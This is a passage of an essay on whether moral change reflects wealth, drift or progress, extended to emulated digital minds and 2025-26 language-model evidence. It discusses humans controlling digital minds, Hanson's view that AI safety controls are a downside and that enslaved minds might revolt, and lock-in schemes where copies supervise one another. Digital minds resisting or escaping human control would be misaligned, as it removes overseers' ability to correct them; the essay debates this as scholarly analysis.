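Huemer also chose his nine matters after seeing how they had changed. If thirty moral views had moved at random, about fifteen would have moved in the liberal direction, and he could have picked his nine from those. He answers that it is difficult to think of any view that moved the other way. Alexander's sceptic offers colonialism, which is on Huemer's own list. Europeans did little colonising before about 1450 and a great deal for centuries afterwards, so someone using Huemer's method in 1750 might have concluded that colonialism was morally right. This shows that a trend can last for three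 hundred years and then reverse. But this is only one example, and Huemer's list would still be impressive with eight items.

So the calculation makes it very implausible that the nine views drifted randomly and independently. It doesn't favour truth over wealth, because wealth is a shared factor that would move all nine together. It also doesn't rule out a shared fashion with momentum, which could have carried them all in either direction.

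### Hanson's three tests

Hanson accepts that values have changed in the way Huemer describes. In *Testing Moral Progress* he asks whether the changes look like learning. If they do, they should be fastest when people gain the most relevant information, happen worldwide, and follow no predictable trend.

Huemer's theory explains the pace of change fairly well. He says the trend accelerated in the last two centuries, and far more people could read, travel and argue in print in 1900 than in 1700. But literacy and travel also grew with wealth, so the wealth account explains the acceleration fairly well too.

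The test of whether learning is worldwide is harder for him, because national values have grown further apart on most survey questions since 1981. Hanson objects that we have seen "change, not convergence". If support for a view rises from 20 to 50 percent in one country and from 60 to 90 percent in another, both have changed by 30 points, but the gap between them is still 40 points.

Slavery complicates the idea of convergence even more. A few centuries ago, most governments allowed it. They disagreed most in the middle of the nineteenth century, when some had abolished it and others hadn't, and today they agree that it should be banned. Since the world moved from one near-consensus to another, Huemer can't rest his case on agreement alone and has to explain why it moved toward abolition.

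Huemer can reply that convergence takes time even in science, and that some people in rich countries still believe God created the Earth in 4004 BC. This is true, but it doesn't explain why some societies are so far ahead of others. He could say that the leading societies are less biased, but he would then need to explain why, and national income already predicts a good part of the difference.

Hanson's claim that learning produces **no predictable trend** follows from a short piece of probability theory. Suppose that a learner gives a claim H the probability P(H), which we can call her credence. She is about to see some evidence, which will be either E or not E. Afterwards her credence will be P(H | E) or P(H | not E). Before she looks, the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must be

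P(E)·P(H | E) + P(not E)·P(H | not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

Today's credence therefore equals the credence she expects to have tomorrow. The same is true at every later date, so past changes in her credence don't help her predict the direction of the next. (Her steps may get smaller as she becomes surer, so this isn't exactly a walk decided by coin tosses, but she can't predict its direction either.)

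However, this result is about what the learner herself can expect. Suppose she starts at 1/2 and takes a test that gives the right answer two-thirds of the time. Her credence will go to 2/3 if the test supports the claim and 1/3 if it doesn't. She thinks these equally likely, so she expects to stay at 1/2 on average. But if the claim is in fact true, the test will support it two times in three, and her average credence afterwards will be

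(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

The table shows what happens if she repeats the test and the results are independent.

| Number of tests | Average credence if the claim is true | Average credence if it is false | Average the learner herself expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

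Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove that this holds generally. Unless the evidence is useless, a learner's credence in a true claim will rise on average, though the rise can be very slow. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a die is slightly loaded. If it is, one throw will raise her credence to only 10.06 percent on average. They also show that evidence can mislead a learner for a while but is unlikely to mislead her badly. If she starts with 50 percent credence in a true claim, the chance that her credence will ever fall below 1 percent is at most about 15 percent. Huemer could therefore accept some periods of moral decline and still claim that people are learning.

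Someone who already knew that slavery was wrong, and that people were learning this, would expect a trend toward abolition. Huemer says he is in this position, but the sceptic won't grant that he knows these things. Huemer can still propose "liberal views are true, and people slowly learn the truth" as a hypothesis and test its predictions. This isn't circular, and the trend supports his hypothesis over the rival hypothesis that people are slowly learning illiberal truths. It gives his hypothesis less support over a rival that also predicts a liberal trend, such as the wealth account.

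Trends also occur in real science, where nobody doubts that people are learning. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge using oil drops and got a figure about 0.6 percent too low because he had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. The physicist Richard Feynman said in a 1974 lecture that later measurements rose gradually until they settled at a higher figure. He thought physicists who got a result far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, while those who got one close to his didn't look so hard.

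The reformers in Huemer's account behave much like Feynman's physicists. They stay close to what their predecessors believed, so society reaches the truth by small steps that an outsider could predict. Hanson's third test therefore counts strongly against a theory of ideal moral learners but only weakly against Huemer's. The test of worldwide learning is a stronger objection to Huemer's theory.

### Wealth and temptation

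Huemer considers whether wealth caused the trend. People might have genes that incline them to illiberal views when they are poor and in danger, and to liberal ones when they are rich and safe. He replies that it is unclear why evolution would have favoured such genes, and that aristocrats were rich and safe but oppressed everyone else. If the genes instead respond to the wealth of a whole society, he thinks evolution had no chance to produce them, because nearly all societies were poor until recently.

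The reply about evolution is weak. Hanson answers in *Testing Moral Progress* that nobody can fully explain how genes lead to values in any setting, and that a response to wealth needn't be useful today. Humans can also respond to situations that evolution never prepared them for. In Alexander's dialogue, the sceptic asks which gene makes us take an aeroplane when we are in a hurry and a bus when we want to save money.

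The aristocrats are a better objection, at least to the idea that personal wealth makes people liberal. They also show that people can hold some "forager values" without others. Hanson says that the elites of farming societies lived more like foragers, and he may be right about their leisure and love affairs, but they seldom thought that peasants were their equals. He can still say, as he does to Caplan, that liberal values depend on the wealth of a whole society.

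Alexander's sceptic suggests several ways wealth and technology might change values. Where infectious disease is common, disgust and suspicion of strangers protect people, so sanitation and antibiotics should make them more relaxed about sex and foreigners. Penicillin made promiscuity less dangerous. Guns gave ordinary men the military importance once reserved for knights, which may have led to democracy. People also find it easier to have principles when they give up nothing to keep them. The American South, which could grow cotton, developed an elaborate defence of slavery, while the North had less to gain from slavery. The sceptic predicts that people will suddenly start to respect animals once someone invents meat grown in vats.

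The other speaker points out that disease hardly explains slavery, and that he could just as easily tell a story in which wealth makes people less compassionate because they no longer meet anyone who is starving. If a theory can explain either result, neither is evidence for it. The prediction about meat is better, since it could turn out to be false.

Near the end the sceptic concedes that perhaps concern for others has always been the value that would prevail if nothing competed with it, and that less competes with it in rich societies than ever before. This is close to the progress account. If people judge best when they have nothing to gain, then wealth improves their judgement by removing temptations. The same change in values can then be caused by wealth and also be moral progress.

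The accounts still differ on what happens when the temptation returns. People should reject slavery even when it would pay if they have learned that it is wrong, but take it up again if they had only been free of temptation. The dialogue's sceptic expects them to take it up again, and says that if civilization collapsed, the old morality would be back "in the blink of an eye". Britain's refusal to restore slavery when sugar production fell is some evidence that people had learned it was wrong. But Britain was growing rich in other ways, so the refusal didn't cost it very much.

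### Self-interest and sympathy

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, thinks most of Huemer's trend happened simply because people dislike being bullied, robbed and killed. In any society the majority want fair treatment for themselves, and they tend to get it when they are strong enough to insist. A dozen foragers could bring down a bully, but peasants usually couldn't defeat an army, so change was slow in farming societies. Cofnas sees the equality of foragers as an earlier convergence on liberal norms, driven by self-interest. The evidence Singh and Glowacki collected makes that equality less certain than he believes, but his argument about majorities doesn't depend on it.

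Cofnas is especially convincing about violence. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their enemies. People like him already know that war is bad and need someone to enforce a truce. Cofnas also observes that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, though nobody thinks Americans disapprove of murder more than they did. War and murder are therefore the weakest evidence about values on Huemer's list.

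But peace may change values later. Cofnas suggests that people become more sensitive to violence as they see less of it. Europeans once burned criminals in public, then hanged them in public, then hanged them in private, and many countries eventually stopped executing anyone. On this explanation, people's values did change, but nobody had to discover a new argument or moral fact.

Self-interest better explains why slaves and women wanted rights than why others granted them. Cofnas gives two further causes: people sympathise with those they know, and one group's success encourages the next. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the state's new constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Olympe de Gouges, whom the French revolutionaries later executed, published a declaration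 of the rights of woman two years after they declared the rights of man.

Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries, if they had recognised a moral truth about equality, did not see that it applied to slaves and women. Huemer would answer that reformers see only a little further than their neighbours. An explanation based on self-interest predicts slightly different blind spots. If self-interest is the cause, reformers should overlook the people whose rights would most harm their own interests, as slave-owning revolutionaries did. Locke's refusal to tolerate atheists fits Huemer's explanation better, because Locke had little to gain from it.

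Attitudes to foreigners fit Cofnas's theory better. People in many countries now support equality among citizens, but hardly any politician proposes to share a nation's wealth with the world according to need. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters that Cofnas cites, 57 percent thought their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 percent thought it spent too little. Foreigners can't vote or riot in America, so on his theory they should be among the last to benefit. But he admits that concern for animals has grown, even though they can't vote or riot either.

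Cofnas concludes that the causes of the trend, self-interest and empathy, have nothing to do with moral truth. Self-interest serves whoever has it, and empathy evolved because it helped animals raise their young and cooperate. This is a serious problem for Huemer, who thinks that moral truths are independent of anyone's mind and that people grasp them by intellect. It is a much smaller problem for a realist like Railton, who can say that people who protest against what hurts them, and others who feel for them, are responding to the facts that matter. So Cofnas and Huemer disagree partly about what moral truth would consist of, which no historical record can settle.

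Hopster also rejects moral truths independent of our minds, but his account allows for learning. The causes of moral change he gives include lessons from experience, such as those of the world wars, and people's wish to treat like cases alike. Someone who believes in the weaker version of the progress account, without moral realism, could accept all of this. The progress account could therefore be right even if Huemer is wrong about moral truth.

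Hopster adds two facts that count against the idea that people discover moral truths by intellect. People disputed the morality of slavery long before the campaigns against it succeeded, and Hopster cites research by Pleasants which found that they succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. The people who changed moral opinion were also seldom the small groups of experts we might expect if moral truths were like difficult theorems. More often they were groups demanding their due. Hopster predicts that a society's values will change most when new kinds of people join the argument, which historians could check case by case.

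Agreement can thus have causes that have nothing to do with good reasons. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a realist who appeals to agreement therefore needs separate evidence that people reached it for the right reasons. This seems right, and even a long list of changes can't supply that evidence.

### Schwitzgebel's test

A better test would look at how values move from different starting points. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines scoring every culture from −1 to +1 on each of 26 values, such as racial equality and sexual purity. Suppose the correct score on one value is +0.8. If values improve, cultures near that score should stay near it or soon return, and a culture at −0.6 should move toward it over time, though with setbacks. He calls the first pattern magnetism and the second direction. If values wander at random,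 no score should be hard to leave, and some cultures should move up while others move down.

Schwitzgebel thinks comparing cultures is especially useful. A reader pointed out that a random walk with momentum can look like a long arc within a single culture. Schwitzgebel replied that separate cultures should still move in different directions if only momentum is at work.

Magnetism alone wouldn't show that values improve. Schwitzgebel mentions another possibility, "Capitalist Dominance", in which history has an arc but not a moral one. The wealth account also predicts that values are drawn toward some score, but one that depends on income. To tell the accounts apart, we would have to see whether cultures that grew rich and then poor were drawn back toward their old values or stayed near the ones they had reached when rich.

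Schwitzgebel says the test would need a systematic survey of many cultures over several centuries, and ideally over millennia. Some cultures would have to start out less liberal than the supposed magnet and others more liberal. Nearly all large societies in 1700 were less liberal than rich countries are now, so their later rise in liberalism can't show whether the rise would stop at some score. We would also need income estimates for the same places and dates.

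Errors in the scores could also produce false signs of magnetism. Suppose that cultures' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and never change, and that historians' estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. Some cultures will seem extreme at one date only because of error, and will look more ordinary at the next. On average, cultures will appear to move a fifth of the way back toward the mean, since 0.15² / (0.3² + 0.15²) = 0.2. To estimate this error and allow for it, researchers would have to score each culture several times from independent sources.

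Independent sources are scarce for most of history. Surveys of values go back only a few decades, and for earlier periods we mostly have laws, scriptures and books by educated men of high rank. A slave in ancient Athens may have thought about slavery much as we do, but would probably have left no record of it. Some of the apparent change in values could therefore be due to a change in whose values were written down.

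Contact between cultures is an even harder problem. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had practically no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet when the Spanish arrived they found farming empires with hereditary rulers, nobles and state religions, and the Aztecs had slaves. That looks like magnetism, but toward hierarchy, as Morris would expect of large farming societies. The liberal trend has no such independent second case, because European traders and armies had brought most of the world's societies into contact by the time the trend became strong.

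## How would copying, selection and exact storage change the answer?

Every past society consisted of minds that ran at about the same speed, could not be copied and eventually died. Digital minds would differ in all three respects, so a cause of value change that hardly matters for humans could matter a great deal for them. Speed and copying would both make random drift stronger, but selection among copies would probably have a much larger effect. Selection could transform a population's values within a year. Exact storage, however, might stop them from changing at all.

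### A thousand years in one

Hanson expects a typical em to run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, and calls such a mind a kilo-em. In one calendar year it would live through 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years. Suppose that em values drift as fast per subjective year as human values do, with random steps of 0.05 per generation as before. Em values would then typically move 0.32 in a calendar year and human values 0.01, a ratio of √1,000, or about 32.

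A constant push would move the values of kilo-ems 1,000 times as far in a year as it moves ours. A push of 0.01 takes 25 generations to overtake random movement, which is 625 years for humans and seven and a half months for kilo-ems. Speed therefore makes chance less important relative to steady causes, such as moral learning or activists who keep extending the last victory. If something pulls values toward a centre, speed only makes them reach it sooner.

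Calendar time matters most to humans who have to live alongside ems. An official who checked on kilo-ems once a year would miss about 1,000 subjective years of their history each time. Hanson prefers to measure change against economic growth, which makes the difference between ems and us much smaller. He assumes that the em economy doubles every month, which is 83 subjective years for a kilo-em, and values would typically drift 0.09 in that time. By the same calculation, values drift 0.04 while an industrial economy doubles in 15 years, and drifted 0.32 while a farming economy doubled in 1,000 years. Per doubling, em values would therefore be about half as stable as ours, but more stable than those of farmers.

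The assumption that drift per subjective year stays the same is doubtful. Hanson expects "spurs", copies that last a working day at most, to do most of the work. Any doubts a spur develops disappear with it, so a billion subjective years of spur labour might leave a clan's values unchanged. He also thinks that minds become inflexible as they gain experience, and that most ems would be 50 or older. But he expects ems to cluster at speeds about eight times apart, with the faster ones enjoying higher status. If slower ems copied the moral fashions of faster ones, a fashion that lasted eight subjective years for the faster ems would last only one for the slower ems.

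Moral learning would also speed up only where thinking alone is enough. A kilo-em that wanted to know how human children turn out under a new law would have to wait 20,000 subjective years for them to grow up.

### A thousand originals

Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. If all members of a clan agree, an enormous population of ems could drift as much as a small town. Suppose that the clans are equal in size, that half of them hold some value, and that in each generation every clan's place in the economy goes to a clan chosen at random from the generation before. By the formula for chance copying, the share that holds the value would typically shift by √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, in a generation. Among a billion minds that chose independently, it would shift by 0.0016 points. After 40 generations, which would take kilo-ems one calendar year, the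 typical shifts would be about 10 points and 0.01 points.

Unequal clans would make chance more important. If ten clans supplied half of all ems and the other 990 supplied the rest, the choice of originals alone could easily move a value's share 8 points from what it was among the humans they were chosen from. Disagreement within clans would reduce the role of chance. Hanson thinks clans would discourage arguments among their members, but copies that spent centuries in different jobs might still disagree. If each clan split into 1,000 groups whose values changed independently, the shift per generation would fall to 0.05 points.

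Archives could also bring back some views that nobody held any longer. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a copy every five subjective minutes, so if anyone wanted to recover such a view, they would only have to restart an old copy.

However, nobody would choose originals at random. If half of all humans hold a view but 70 percent of the best lawyers and engineers do, copying them shifts the population by 20 percentage points at once. Random drift would take more than a hundred generations to produce a shift that large.

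### Whom employers would copy

In the economy that Oesterheld describes, an em applies for jobs and makes a copy of itself for each job it gets. An em that turns down most jobs therefore makes few copies, and its values become rarer. Let p be the share of ems with some trait, and suppose that in each generation they make 1 + s copies for every copy that other ems make. The share in the next generation, p′, follows from

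p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p).

If the trait starts at 50 percent and s is 1 percent, its share after 40 generations is 60 percent. That 10-point rise is about as large as the typical effect of chance among 1,000 clans. If s is 10 percent, the share is 98 percent. An employer might not notice a 10 percent advantage in a single hiring decision, yet that advantage would nearly eliminate the alternative within a calendar year.

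Selection would favour ems who accept work, copying and the ending of copies. An em who needs a lot of leisure to find life worth living will refuse jobs that others take. One who dislikes the idea of having copies will make few, however good it is at its job. Objecting to the end of a copy would be a large economic disadvantage, as Carl Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. An employer could save an em at its most alert, run it for an hour, delete it and start again from the same saved state. The worker would never be tired, bored or asleep. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, ems who allowed this could bid up the rent on computers until those who objected could no longer pay it.

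But employers would select for behaviour, and different values can produce the same behaviour. An em that expects to survive in its near-copies and one that expects to die for its clan will both finish the job and get copied. Nearly all ems might therefore become willing to end while still disagreeing about whether they would survive in their copies. Humans already disagree about survival. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere.

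Ems would also have reasons to shape their own descendants. Suppose an em cares only about its future selves and makes two copies of itself. It cares equally about both, so it would want them to care about each other, and would train them to do so if it could. A selfish founder could produce a loyal clan this way. Shulman uses the term "superorganisms" for groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and expects such groups to dominate any unregulated market.

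Hanson doubts that ems would need so much devotion. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he argues that property and contracts would achieve most of the same results at lower cost. Before making a copy, an em could agree that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for itself. This would select somewhat for ems who accept such deals peacefully, but less than a superorganism would need. He adds that animals and organisations share values fully only on a small scale, within one brain or one team. This counts against nations of like-minded ems more than against clans, whose members all start from the same brain.

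Employers might also select for docility. According to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan thinks that if owners copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 percent of the details in *The Age of Em* would be wrong. Hanson read up on the economics of slavery and reported in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still couldn't find a reason for all ems to be slaves, let alone slaves without human-like personalities.

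Caplan is probably right about hour-long tasks under close supervision, which Hanson himself says would make up much of the work. He is less convincing about managers and negotiators, since an employer gains little from a negotiator who gives way to everyone.

### What Oesterheld expects ems to value

Oesterheld drew up a list of likely em values, mostly from Hanson's book. The table gives the main entries and sorts them by cause.

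| What ems would value or believe | Reason | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A life of work, and many copies of themselves | Ems who want these make more copies | Selection |
| The clan more than any single copy | Ems who object to short-lived copies lose work | Selection |
| Cooperation, patience, respect for law, trade with foreigners | These tend to go with intelligence, which employers want | Selection |
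| Peace more than excitement | Most ems would be in late middle age or older | Selection for productive ages |
| Their own existence, with little resentment | An earlier copy accepted the job they were made for | Circumstances |
| Their jobs, perhaps more than ethical causes | The job is the reason they exist | Circumstances |
| Animals, more than humans do | They don't eat animals or test drugs on them | Circumstances |
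| Wild nature, less than humans do | They can visit virtual parks and don't depend on ecosystems | Circumstances |
| Other people's suffering, less than humans do | They seldom suffer | Circumstances |
| Other people, more than humans do | Most have no children to put first | Circumstances |
| Equal concern for minds in brains and in computers | They run on computers | Circumstances |
| Consciousness as a matter of degree | Minds would differ in speed, and some would be partial | Circumstances |
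| Farmer values | They earn little | Wealth |

Oesterheld would let such arguments shift a probability by single percentage points at most, so someone who thought it 50 percent likely that ems would care more about animals than humans do might move to 53 percent. If each of the thirteen entries had a 53 percent chance of being right and they were independent, all of them would be right about once in 4,000 times. So the list doesn't describe a typical em. In fact, the entries aren't independent, because most of them assume a competitive market with little regulation and could all be wrong if that assumption is wrong. The two reasons about concern for others also support opposite conclusions.

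Only the last row depends on income, so even if Hanson is right about wealth, his theory would explain only a small part of what might change. The entry on animals could also count as moral progress if minds judge a practice more fairly when they don't profit from it.

Oesterheld worries about who would supply the originals. Children might adapt to an em economy more easily than adults, so scanning them could become profitable. Ruthless countries would then have an advantage, and parents with psychopathic traits might be more willing to volunteer their children, who would be more likely than average to share those traits.

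### Would competition end cultural drift?

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether digital minds would fix the drift he sees in modern culture. He thinks **selection** would become much stronger, because minds on subsistence wages could succumb to poverty, disease and war as our ancestors did. A reader objected that people could easily prevent these in a virtual world, especially disease. That seems right about disease, but minds in a virtual world would still have to pay for the computers they run on, so they could still be poor.

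Hanson is unsure whether digital minds would become more or less varied. Cheap communication and travel, specialisation and crowding into cities would push them toward a single world culture, but groups might also adapt to digital life in different ways and become less alike. This uncertainty matters more than Hanson's essay suggests, because selection works only on differences. When s is small, the formula above implies that a trait's share changes by about s × p(1 − p) in a generation. With s at 10 percent, a norm held by half the population gains about 2.5 percentage points, while one held by 99.9 percent gains about 0.01. If nearly everyone shared a harmful norm, even fierce competition would take a long time to remove it.

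Hanson also thinks norms and status markers improve only when whole cultures compete, because it is hard for one person to keep a norm that their associates reject. A market that bankrupts inefficient clans would not necessarily make cultures compete, since the clans might all share one culture. His hope seems best founded if each clan has its own traditions, which is possible, since he expects clans to be units of finance and politics.

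Hanson sees no reason for the natural rate of drift to change, but he expects humans to impose strong controls out of fear that digital minds will have the wrong goals. Enslaved minds might be unable to form their own cultures, in which case competition among such cultures could not correct the drift. Humans and digital minds would then keep drifting until the slaves revolted, which might go badly for humans. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of efforts to make AI safe, and it is one if he is right that modern culture is failing. Someone who thinks human values are sound and fears what competition would do to them will see the same controls as a benefit.

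Whether humans could keep control is also in dispute. In a July 2016 Econlib post, Caplan argued that they could, because owners would breed ems for docility as farmers breed animals, and because treating ems well would cost more as their numbers grew. Hanson had already commented on Econlib that control isn't always easy, pointing to how little control shareholders have over large companies. Speed strengthens Hanson's point, because a kilo-em lives for almost a year while a human supervisor sleeps for eight hours. Humans would have to rely on other digital minds for supervision, and those minds' values could change too.

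Control over digital minds might even affect the values of the humans who exercise it. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how social norms change among people who use AI often. They warn that values can become locked in when the AI's alignment doesn't adapt. If people held digital minds to the norms of one decade and then asked those minds for advice every day, they might find it hard to change their own norms.

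### Who benefits from selection?

Selection favours whatever gets copied, which may not be good for the minds involved or for anyone else. Humans have bred chickens in enormous numbers, but few people would say a factory-farmed chicken has a good life. If owners decide which ems to copy, selection serves the owners to the extent that they choose well. In open competition nobody decides, and the minds that copy themselves most become common.

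In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson expects that with enough evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will value having descendants directly. Humans instead have a jumble of desires, such as those for food, sex and status, that once led to children. In changing surroundings, he argues, a mind that knew it wanted descendants and worked out how to get them would do better than one with such a jumble. Governments would not prevent this change, because minds would evolve to win a government's favour as a means of having descendants. The only way he sees to avoid it is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks that civilization would risk slow decay, and that avoiding the change isn't worth that risk.

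Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers", in which people upload their minds and evolution takes a direction we should regard as highly undesirable. In Shulman's summary of the danger, competition could remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. In his December 2025 keynote (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), Millidge questioned whether competition among AIs would destroy all values. There is some reason to doubt that it would, since cooperation and curiosity may help minds to prosper, but this would protect only values that give a competitive advantage. Hanson accepts that in some conditions the best way to reproduce might also achieve other things we value, but warns that such conditions could be hard to maintain.

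How selection affects beliefs matters for the progress account. On Hanson's theory, selection favours both accurate beliefs and a desire for descendants, so ems should become better at noticing factual errors, including those behind many moral mistakes. They would have no similar reason to notice that a profitable practice is wrong.

### Could stored minds keep values fixed?

Human traditions change partly because each generation learns them imperfectly from the last. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that computers could practically eliminate this source of change. The simplest method is to store several copies of all the information and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a year, the errors are independent, and a machine corrects them once a year. With three copies, the chance that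 the majority is wrong after a year is about 1 in 3,400. With five, it is about 1 in 100,000. With 31, a mind stored as 10^15 bits would have about a 0.3 percent chance of any uncorrected error in a million years. An owner could keep the copies in different places so that no local disaster would destroy them all.

A perfect record can still be hard to apply. We have the text of the Bible but can't ask its authors about new technologies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing whole minds that could act as judges. When a difficult case came up, an institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the case and ask for a ruling. To make the ruling depend less on how the case was presented, it could show many copies the evidence in different orders, let them discuss it and have them vote. It could also regularly reset its other workers to a tested state, and have copies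 that had learned less supervise those that had learned more.

Voting removes errors only if the judges make them independently. If each of 1,001 judges independently has a 10 percent chance of erring, the majority will almost never be wrong. But these judges would be copies of one mind, so an argument that converts one of them may convert them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this problem but answer that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments. In the extreme, it could end progress in philosophy, and even in technology, so that it never faced a case its founders hadn't foreseen.

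Their claim is about what would be feasible, and depends on several conditions:

- AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.
- People can give AI systems goals close enough to the intended ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is easier than the general alignment problem, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could ban its competitors.
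- The institution has uncontested economic and military power, and can monitor anyone who might threaten it.
- It meets no alien civilization as strong as itself.

*AGI and Lock-in* presents the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption as solid, but expresses less confidence that AI systems would stay loyal, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. It expresses the most confidence in stability for millions of years on Earth, which is compatible with complete stagnation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime can hardly guarantee the permanent loyalty of its human supporters, but would find it much easier with AI supporters. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer, which is some evidence that supporters' loyalty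 matters more than the leader's lifespan.

Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software rots even though we can copy it perfectly. His examples don't quite match the proposal, since nobody can restart a city from a saved state. Software is the closest match, and old programs usually fail because their environment has changed. A stored judge would have the same problem in a world it no longer understood, which may be why the most secure versions of lock-in involve preventing the world from changing.

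It may also be impossible to store values separately from everything else. Hanson argued against Shulman that nobody knows whether the values of a large mind are separable from its other parts. *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* by Tomasik makes a similar point about societies, whose goals may result from many agents with no single goal in common. Storing whole minds avoids the need to find the values inside them, but a copy that is reset every evening can't build on what it learned. Hanson also doubts that anyone could easily merge the skills of copies that had specialised in different jobs.

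Competitors who kept learning might therefore overtake the institution, and if it improved its own minds to keep up, each improvement would risk changing their goals. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally altering a mind's goals. The original goals would then have a 37 percent chance of surviving a million changes, and almost no chance of surviving a billion. Dominance is such an important condition because an institution without serious competitors would not have to take this risk to keep up. Even if every mind kept its own values perfectly, the values of the population would still change if some minds gained copies and influence at the expense of minds with different values.

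Tomasik finds it very unclear whether lasting preservation of values will ever happen, but gives a good reason not to dismiss it. Values could drift until they become fixed, just as a golf ball that rolls around long enough may fall into a hole and stay there. A civilization with a 0.1 percent chance each year of fixing its values permanently would have a 63 percent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. He also expects values to drift a long way first, perhaps until we would find them completely alien.

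Moral truth might make lock-in harder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if some form of moral realism holds, all institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up behaving similarly. Only those that refused to think about certain questions could then keep whatever values they liked. MacAskill favors a long period of reflection before anyone locks in values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a period could also fix values permanently. This seems a serious objection to any plan that doesn't explain how that power would end.

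### How the three accounts fare

| Feature | Wealth | Drift | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Little change, except that everything happens sooner | Stronger by the calendar, but weaker relative to steady causes | Stronger where thinking is enough |
| Few originals | Weaker, because the histories of a thousand people count for more | Stronger, though still weak beside selection | Weaker, because there are fewer independent critics |
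| Selection | Weaker, because employers can produce farmer values at any wage | Weaker if cultures differ, little changed if they don't | Stronger for factual beliefs, weaker for unprofitable moral ones |
| Exact storage | Weaker, because reset minds don't adapt to their income | Much weaker for whatever people store | Could protect moral knowledge or moral errors |

Selection is the greatest problem for the wealth account, partly because its effects could be mistaken for those of wealth. But researchers could tell the two causes apart by placing copies of the same ems in rich and poor communities for fifty subjective years, which would take kilo-ems less than three weeks. The rich copies should become more tolerant and fonder of leisure if wealth is the cause, whereas if selection is, the two groups should stay alike until someone changes which minds get copied.

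Timing also matters, because storage preserves whatever values exist when someone starts using it. Anyone who wanted to preserve the first ems' values, or to give those ems time to reflect, would have to act before market selection replaced most of them.

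## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the closest evidence about digital minds comes from language models, AI systems that learn to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Researchers can question a model thousands of times and rerun it under different conditions, which historians can't do with a society. So far, most models answer value surveys like people in rich Western countries, groups of models settle on shared habits instead of drifting randomly, and more capable models agree more with one another. These results seem to bear on all three explanations of value change (wealth, random drift and moral progress), but shared training text could have produced each result.

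### Why the evidence is weak

A model's stated values may not guide what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were so consistent that a single ranking predicted about 94 percent of those held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the writer had been promised.

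| Difference between the two requests | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", or "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when someone urged them to, but writing for their favourite causes made no detectable difference. A person who cared about a cause would probably try harder for it. But this was a test of effort, and values could affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time, though this measured only what they said they would choose.

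Models also reproduce the views of whoever wrote their training text. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes an article in The Economist about Talkie, a model whose training text all dates from before 1931. Talkie's answers describe God as extremely important and express great pride in British citizenship. It was stricter on law and order than any of the newest models The Economist tested. Talkie acquired the values of an earlier, poorer time from text, without ever having been poor or afraid.

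The language of a question can change a model's answer for the same reason. The Economist also reports that Hannah Waight and her colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. A difference like this between two human populations would look like a difference in values, but here a single model gave both sets of answers.

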